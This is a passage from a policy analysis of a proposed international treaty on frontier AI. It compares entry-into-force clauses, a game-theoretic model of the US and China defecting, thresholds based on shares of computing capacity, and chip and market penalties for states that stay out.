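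Other researchers have proposed a framework convention, in which states first ratify general commitments and later negotiate detailed protocols. One version lists nine possible protocols. A framework would make the first vote easier, but each protocol would normally need its own ratifications and its own entry-into-force clause. A legislature that had approved the framework could still leave all the demanding protocols unratified. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend listing the protocols at the outset with timelines for negotiating them, which would put pressure on diplomats to negotiate the protocols but not on legislatures to ratify them.

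| Text | Who must join | When it starts | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Five signatories, including three Council members | Three to four months after the fifth ratification | No vote in the Conference of the Parties |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft | No rule | No rule, but deadlines run from the start | Almost no AI chips, and force as a last resort |
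| Scher and colleagues' agreement | In practice, the United States and China | No rule, with chip controls phased in over two years | Almost no AI chips, and force as a last resort |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | The United States and China, for it to be effective | No rule, with pauses only after a finding of unacceptable risk | No penalty specified |
| Trager's certification scheme | Each country seeks certification | No common date | Restrictions on trade in AI products |

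### Would the leading country join?

Three of these proposals depend on both the United States and China joining, or at least assume that major powers will join. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple game to examine when joining would be in these countries' interest. The guarantees in the title are proposed security processors that would let AI chips prove how their owners had used them and could block prohibited uses.

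In the game, two rival powers have an agreement, and each must decide whether to keep it or secretly break it. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one breaks it, both end up in a race to build the most powerful AI. The winner gets more than 1, the loser gets nothing, and if the race ends in catastrophe both get nothing. The country that broke the agreement can therefore expect:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × its chance of winning

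The agreement is stable if this comes to less than 1. Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 and that an uncontrolled race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. They base the 10 per cent partly on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. Under these assumptions, the agreement is stable if the first country to break it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection makes a chance that high unlikely, because the other country can respond before falling far behind.

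| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | The agreement holds if the first to break it has a chance of winning below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

The result depends heavily on how much a country values winning. At a value of 2 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a modest advantage would make breaking the agreement worthwhile. The paper suggests that countries which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might value winning at between 2 and 10.

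Joining is a similar decision, except that one country may already be ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that, given plausible values, even a leading country with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race might join. With the values in their main example, it would not, because it could expect 1.08 from the race and only 1 from the agreement. If winning is worth 1.5, such a country would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent.

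The trailing country could expect only 0.27 from the race, so it would have good reason to offer concessions. If it could transfer 0.1 of its own gain to the leader, both would prefer the agreement. It might do this through a trade deal or by accepting more intrusive inspections on its own territory. The leader would be holding out for concessions, as Russia did before ratifying Kyoto, but unlike Russia, it would do better by refusing the agreement if it received none.

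The game probably makes agreement look somewhat too attractive, because it treats losing to a rival as equivalent to a global catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that countries would usually prefer defeat by other people to destruction by AI. The game also leaves out legislatures. In the game, a government that refuses to join enters the race, but a real senator who leaves a treaty in committee may believe that the country can still join next year. Waiting may even look like the better choice if the country's lead is growing.

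A chip ban on non-parties could change the leader's decision. If it cut the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 70 per cent, the race would be worth about 0.95, so the leader would do better to join. But if the agreement could not enter into force without both powers, its ban could not start until the leader had joined. The test ban treaty has the same problem. The other country and its allies would have to restrict the leader's supplies before the treaty was in force, and they could do that only if the leader depended on them for something it could not make itself.

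## How these clauses would work in a treaty on frontier AI

The United States and China do nearly all frontier AI development, so a treaty limiting it would achieve little unless both eventually joined. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two countries have an even larger share of the computing used to train leading models, almost all of it according to a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's data.

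### Talks, an appeal and a bill

The American and Chinese governments have started talking about AI, but they have not announced anything that a legislature would have to ratify. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Washington that September, they added a channel for handling AI incidents, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

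Trump's statements on AI regulation have varied. At the United Nations in September, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. After Shenzhen, he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He has been more consistent about the American lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put it at a year or more and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". A government this confident of winning has the least reason to join a treaty. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026).

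On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 states and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The call is not binding and defines no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

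Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Even if the bill passed, a president would have to negotiate any agreement and put it to a vote. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

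### Four clauses compared

Drafters of a frontier AI treaty could choose any of the four kinds of clause, or combine them.

| Clause | Who could block the treaty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any 20 states | No single state | It could start without the United States and China |
| The United States and China by name | Either of them | Each can hold out, and penalties cannot start first |
| States with 90 per cent of computing capacity | The United States, and perhaps China | The shares are uncertain and keep changing |
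| A fixed date, with a fallback | Depends on the fallback | An easy fallback removes the pressure to meet the date |

The 20 states whose leaders signed the September call could meet a threshold of 20 ratifications by themselves. The treaty would then be in force without either of the countries that build frontier models, just as the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons is in force without any nuclear-armed state. Raising the threshold to 60 would delay entry into force but still wouldn't require either country to join.

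Naming the United States and China as required ratifiers solves this problem directly. It also protects whichever legislature goes first, because neither country is bound until the other has ratified. The treaty would provide the kind of assurance about China that Jesse Helms wanted in 1997. The two governments could deposit their ratifications on the same day, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. But either could also hold out for concessions, and the country ahead in AI could delay ratifying while its lead grew.

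### Counting computing capacity

A weighted threshold would work similarly without naming any state. Suppose the United States has 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15 per cent and all other states together have 15 per cent.

| Threshold | Which ratifications would meet it | Is China needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | The United States alone | No |
| 80% | The United States, plus China or other states with 10% | No |
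| 90% | The United States, China and other states with 5% | Yes |

China could block entry into force at a threshold of 90 per cent but not at 80, because the other states have 85 per cent between them. The United States could block it at either threshold, because the other states have only 30 per cent. Drafters would also want to require a minimum number of states, as the Kyoto Protocol did, because otherwise one country could bring the treaty into force by itself, as the first row shows.

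A state is indispensable only if the threshold is higher than the combined share of all other states. On Epoch AI's current figures, the rest of the world has about 18 per cent, which brings the combined share of all states except China to 90 per cent. They could just meet a 90 per cent threshold without China, but only if all of them ratified. China would still be pivotal in practice, but would not have the certain veto it has in the illustration. A 95 per cent threshold would restore that veto, but would also give one to any other state or bloc with more than 5 per cent.

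The estimates also change. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 China had 15 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and the United States about three quarters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future, puts China's share at about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power, and assumes that it will reach 15 per cent by 2031. A 90 per cent threshold could therefore require China's ratification in one year and not in another.

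Whether the rest of the world could reach 90 per cent without China depends on how the treaty assigns chips to countries. Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing capacity abroad, mostly in Malaysia, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If Epoch AI's 10 per cent covers only chips inside China, adding the rented ones would raise China's share to about 12.5 per cent and put 90 out of reach for the others. Smuggling also makes the chips harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025.

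A clause that counts computing capacity would also need to specify whether to count it by ownership or by location, because five American companies hold an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and some of it is abroad. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a survey of 47 countries and territories, distinguishes where companies have their headquarters from where they operate. Swiss companies, for example, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one involves production or operations in Switzerland. Liu and Turobov point out that neither connection alone gives a government control. For a treaty that relies on inspections, location is probably the better measure, since inspectors need the consent of the state where the chips are.

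Drafters could avoid these disputes by listing agreed shares in an annex, as the Kyoto Protocol did with 1990 emissions, but the annex would soon be out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for four years, quarterly sales would be about 39 times as large, and most of the world's capacity would have been built after the states agreed on the shares.

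If a treaty depends on two countries, naming them is simpler and probably safer than using a weighted clause. But a weighted clause avoids singling anyone out, which mattered to the drafters of the test ban treaty, and it could account for a third country that built up a large capacity before the treaty entered into force.

### A date and what happens if states miss it

A dated clause might start the treaty on 1 January 2029 if the United States, China and ten other states have ratified by then. How much pressure the date creates depends on what happens if they haven't. If the start is postponed until the last required ratification, as it would have been under the Montreal Protocol, a legislature loses little by missing the date.

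Alternatively, the states that are ready could meet and put the treaty into force without the others, as the cocoa producers and consumers did in 2003. This helps if the absent states are minor. But American senators would be unlikely to accept limits on American companies if the treaty could start without China, and China's leaders would probably feel the same way about the United States. Such a fallback could stop both countries from ratifying.

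A more acceptable fallback would bring into force only the duties that are worthwhile even if the rival power has not joined, such as reporting incidents and registering chips. The limits on training would wait until both powers had joined. A state that had not joined by the fallback date would lose its say in how the reporting system worked. That may not be enough to persuade the US Senate, which has not approved the law of the sea convention despite a similar loss of influence.

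### Starting sooner

The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to go from signature to entry into force, which may be too slow for AI. The civil rights group AlgorithmWatch objected to the September call on these grounds, arguing that a worldwide agreement takes years while companies carry on, and that governments should enforce existing laws against them now (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

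Fixed limits on computing weaken before a treaty enters into force. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the limit in their proposed agreement. If computing needs kept falling at the rate they cite, developers could have matched R1 within that limit by spring 2026, about fifteen months after its release in January 2025, with the agreement still only a proposal.

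Governments could apply part of the treaty provisionally as soon as they signed it. Incident reports, chip registers and joint testing would suit this best, because they mostly need officials' time and companies' cooperation. In the United States, the president could generally apply only what existing law allowed. That already includes some measures, such as the tighter chip export rules that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 without a new vote in Congress. A limit on the AI models private companies may train domestically would probably need new legislation.

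Since Congress would have to legislate anyway, it could approve the agreement in the same bill, which would need fewer Senate votes than a treaty. A single bill would also avoid what happened with the Basel Convention, when the Senate approved the treaty but Congress never passed the laws to carry it out. The 1961 statute on arms agreements allows either method, so if senators objected that limits on a strategic technology belong in a treaty, their objection would be more political than legal.

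The treaty could also introduce its duties in stages. Governments and companies already do something like this outside treaties. On 9 November 2026, a group of them pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026). In a separate arrangement with the White House, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are to set minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027 (TNOnline, *EUA*, 2026).

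Those deadlines are so short because nobody has to ratify anything. A treaty could put similar duties first, which would give legislators some evidence of whether those duties worked before the costly limits applied. As with a framework convention, states might settle for the first stage, so drafters would need to include all the stages in the text that legislatures first approve.

### A start tied to capability

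The treaty could take effect when AI reaches a measured level of ability rather than on a fixed date. For example, its limits on training could apply once two of three designated institutes found that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Legislators who thought current models were safe could vote for this without expecting immediate restrictions, and those who feared rapid progress would have a rule ready. The September call proposes only that states meet when AI reaches such a level.

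The measurement would be contentious. Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Experts could disagree for months about whether a model met that description. The leading country would have reason to argue that it did not, while a country falling behind would have reason to argue the opposite. Companies could also keep their strongest models to themselves, or train them to fall just short of the definition.

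For these reasons, a capability test is a poor condition for entry into force. If the test were disputed, the depositary would have to decide whether the treaty was in force. A safer design would bring the treaty into force in the ordinary way, give its institutes access to models, and use the test to activate particular limits.

Even then, the limits would take effect after the capability had appeared. If testing took three months and the treaty allowed another 180 days before entering into force, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, about nine months would pass before the limits applied. At the current growth rate reported by Epoch AI, that is long enough for the computing power sold each quarter to double. The test would therefore have to detect an earlier, less dangerous ability than the one states wanted to prevent, and the limits would have to follow within days or weeks.

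### Would a known date start a rush?

A date that pushes legislatures to ratify could also push companies to finish their work before it. Suppose that a limit on training starts on 1 January 2029 and exempts existing models. A company that planned to start a six-month training run in October 2028 would miss the date by three months, but it could finish in time if it used twice as many chips. It might take those extra chips from serving customers or from safety testing.

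No AI treaty has set such a date, so the evidence is indirect. According to Epoch AI, Huawei stockpiled foreign chip components and memory in 2024 and 2025 as the United States restricted China's access to them. This suggests that companies hoard when they expect to lose access. But leading AI developers are already in a hurry. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the centre's life. Companies facing such losses have probably ordered nearly all the chips and power they can get, so a treaty date could not speed up construction much. It might slow construction, because investors would expect lower returns from a data centre that might soon be barred from training the largest models. The greater risk is that companies would cut corners with the chips they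 already had.

Drafters could remove the reward by choosing an earlier cut-off. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in 1987, based its limits on consumption in 1986, so a country could not raise its allowance by using more of the chemicals before the protocol took effect. An AI treaty could similarly exempt only models whose training was finished when states adopted the text. A company could still train a larger model before the treaty took effect, but would have to stop using it afterwards. That requirement would be much harder to enforce than a ban on new training, because the model would already exist and someone could copy it.

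The other way to prevent a rush is to give almost no notice. The American rule on rented computing came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later, although existing providers got ninety days to obtain licences. Legislatures could not ratify a treaty in three days, but they could approve in advance one whose limits took effect soon after the last required state joined.

### What members could withhold

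Members of a frontier AI treaty could pressure non-members by withholding chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing, models or access to their markets.

| Penalty | Who controls most of the supply | How outsiders could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Nvidia and other American designers, and TSMC, their manufacturer in Taiwan | Smuggling, or making their own |
| Chipmaking equipment and memory | Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States | Stockpiles, and slow progress at home |
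| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies | Renting through intermediaries |
| The strongest models | American companies | Free downloadable models, or copying |
| Market access | Each importing state, or the EU for its members | Selling elsewhere |

Chips are the strongest of these for now. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's chips account for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Restricting memory and equipment would reinforce a chip ban by preventing outsiders from replacing the chips they had lost.

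Enforcing limits on cloud computing takes a lot of work. The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, an exemption that companies could apply too broadly. ChinaTalk estimates that blocking each tenth of China's rented capacity would delay the growth of China's frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Blocking all of it would therefore delay that growth by about a year.

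### China's own chips and models

China could not easily replace American chips this decade. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Fast memory is the main bottleneck. If Huawei relied only on Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips are also likely to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

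But China already bears much of this penalty. In December 2025 the United States decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China. It still bars sales of newer chips. A penalty encourages a state to join only if joining ends it, so threatening to withhold chips that China already cannot buy would give it no new reason to join. The treaty would have to offer China those chips, perhaps for permitted uses in facilities open to inspectors. American officials who describe AI as a race would find that hard to accept, and the November restrictions took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

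It is also unclear how much China's leaders want American chips. The Treasury secretary said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 because the country was building its own industry (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Yet ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, so Chinese companies apparently still want the chips, even if Beijing would prefer them to buy Chinese ones at home.

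Withholding models would be an even weaker penalty. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and they cannot recall the copies. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate that the American lead in training computing would be worth about 13 months of progress, but that Chinese companies recover roughly half of that by training their models on the outputs of American ones. An outsider that lost access to the best American models could probably use Chinese ones that were some months behind. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is already courting other countries with open-source AI. If China were the outsider, it might even gain customers from the penalty.

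### Could penalties move Congress?

These penalties would put little pressure on Congress to ratify, because American companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft would supply many of the chips and data centres that members withheld from non-members. If the treaty needed American ratification to enter into force, the penalties also could not begin until the United States had ratified.

Other states do control some things that American companies need. Taiwan's TSMC would be hard to replace, as would the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. But Taiwan depends on American military support, and the Netherlands is an American ally. China also has a means of pressure, as it showed in 2025 when it cut rare earth exports to the United States in response to tariffs. However, a Chinese threat could easily turn senators against a treaty they might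 otherwise have considered.

Loss of market access is the most plausible penalty, because American companies have more to lose abroad than Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. A *Statement* (2026) by Aguirre, head of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, urged every country to exclude AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Like port inspections for foreign ships, exclusion might change companies' behavior without giving the Senate a reason to vote on the treaty. Regulators abroad also could not easily check a model that a company kept for its own use.

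Industry could still influence Congress, as chemical companies did in 1997. AI companies might support a treaty on testing. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for common testing standards, which could spare their companies from meeting different rules in each market. A treaty that limited training would probably face well-funded opposition, because it could make computing clusters less valuable, and the biggest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on them in 2026. AI companies also have no obvious substitute for larger models, whereas DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs.

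Evidence that China would accept the same limits might matter more to senators. It would reduce the fear of falling behind, which no chip ban or tariff can do.

### Starting without the two powers

If neither country is ready, other states could begin without them. They could agree on tests, train inspectors and share incident reports, creating a working institution that the United States and China could join later. The members would gain experience with verification, and the Senate would be considering a treaty that already had a record. A large group with common rules would also have more influence over companies than its members have separately. The September signatories include Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have useful markets, equipment makers or data centres.

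The first objection is that these states could limit very little. The signatories have only part of the 18 per cent of computing capacity outside the United States and China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one American site in Indiana. A training limit that covered only these states would hardly affect frontier AI. It could also drive new data centres to countries outside the treaty, since developers care so much about opening them quickly.

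A small coalition would also struggle to impose penalties. Excluding American models could hurt its own businesses more than the American developers, and the United States might retaliate with tariffs or chip restrictions. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so he might treat the coalition as an attempt to constrain American companies. Members could then weaken the rules to protect their access to American technology, which would give the major powers even less reason to take the treaty seriously.

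Some of these problems come from starting every duty at once. A treaty could instead have two thresholds, with testing and incident reports beginning after fifteen ratifications and limits on training only after the United States and China had both joined. Early members would not have to limit training before those two countries did, and neither country could prevent the treaty's institution from starting work. The American and Chinese legislatures would still have little reason to hurry, because the treaty would place almost no burden on either country until it ratified.
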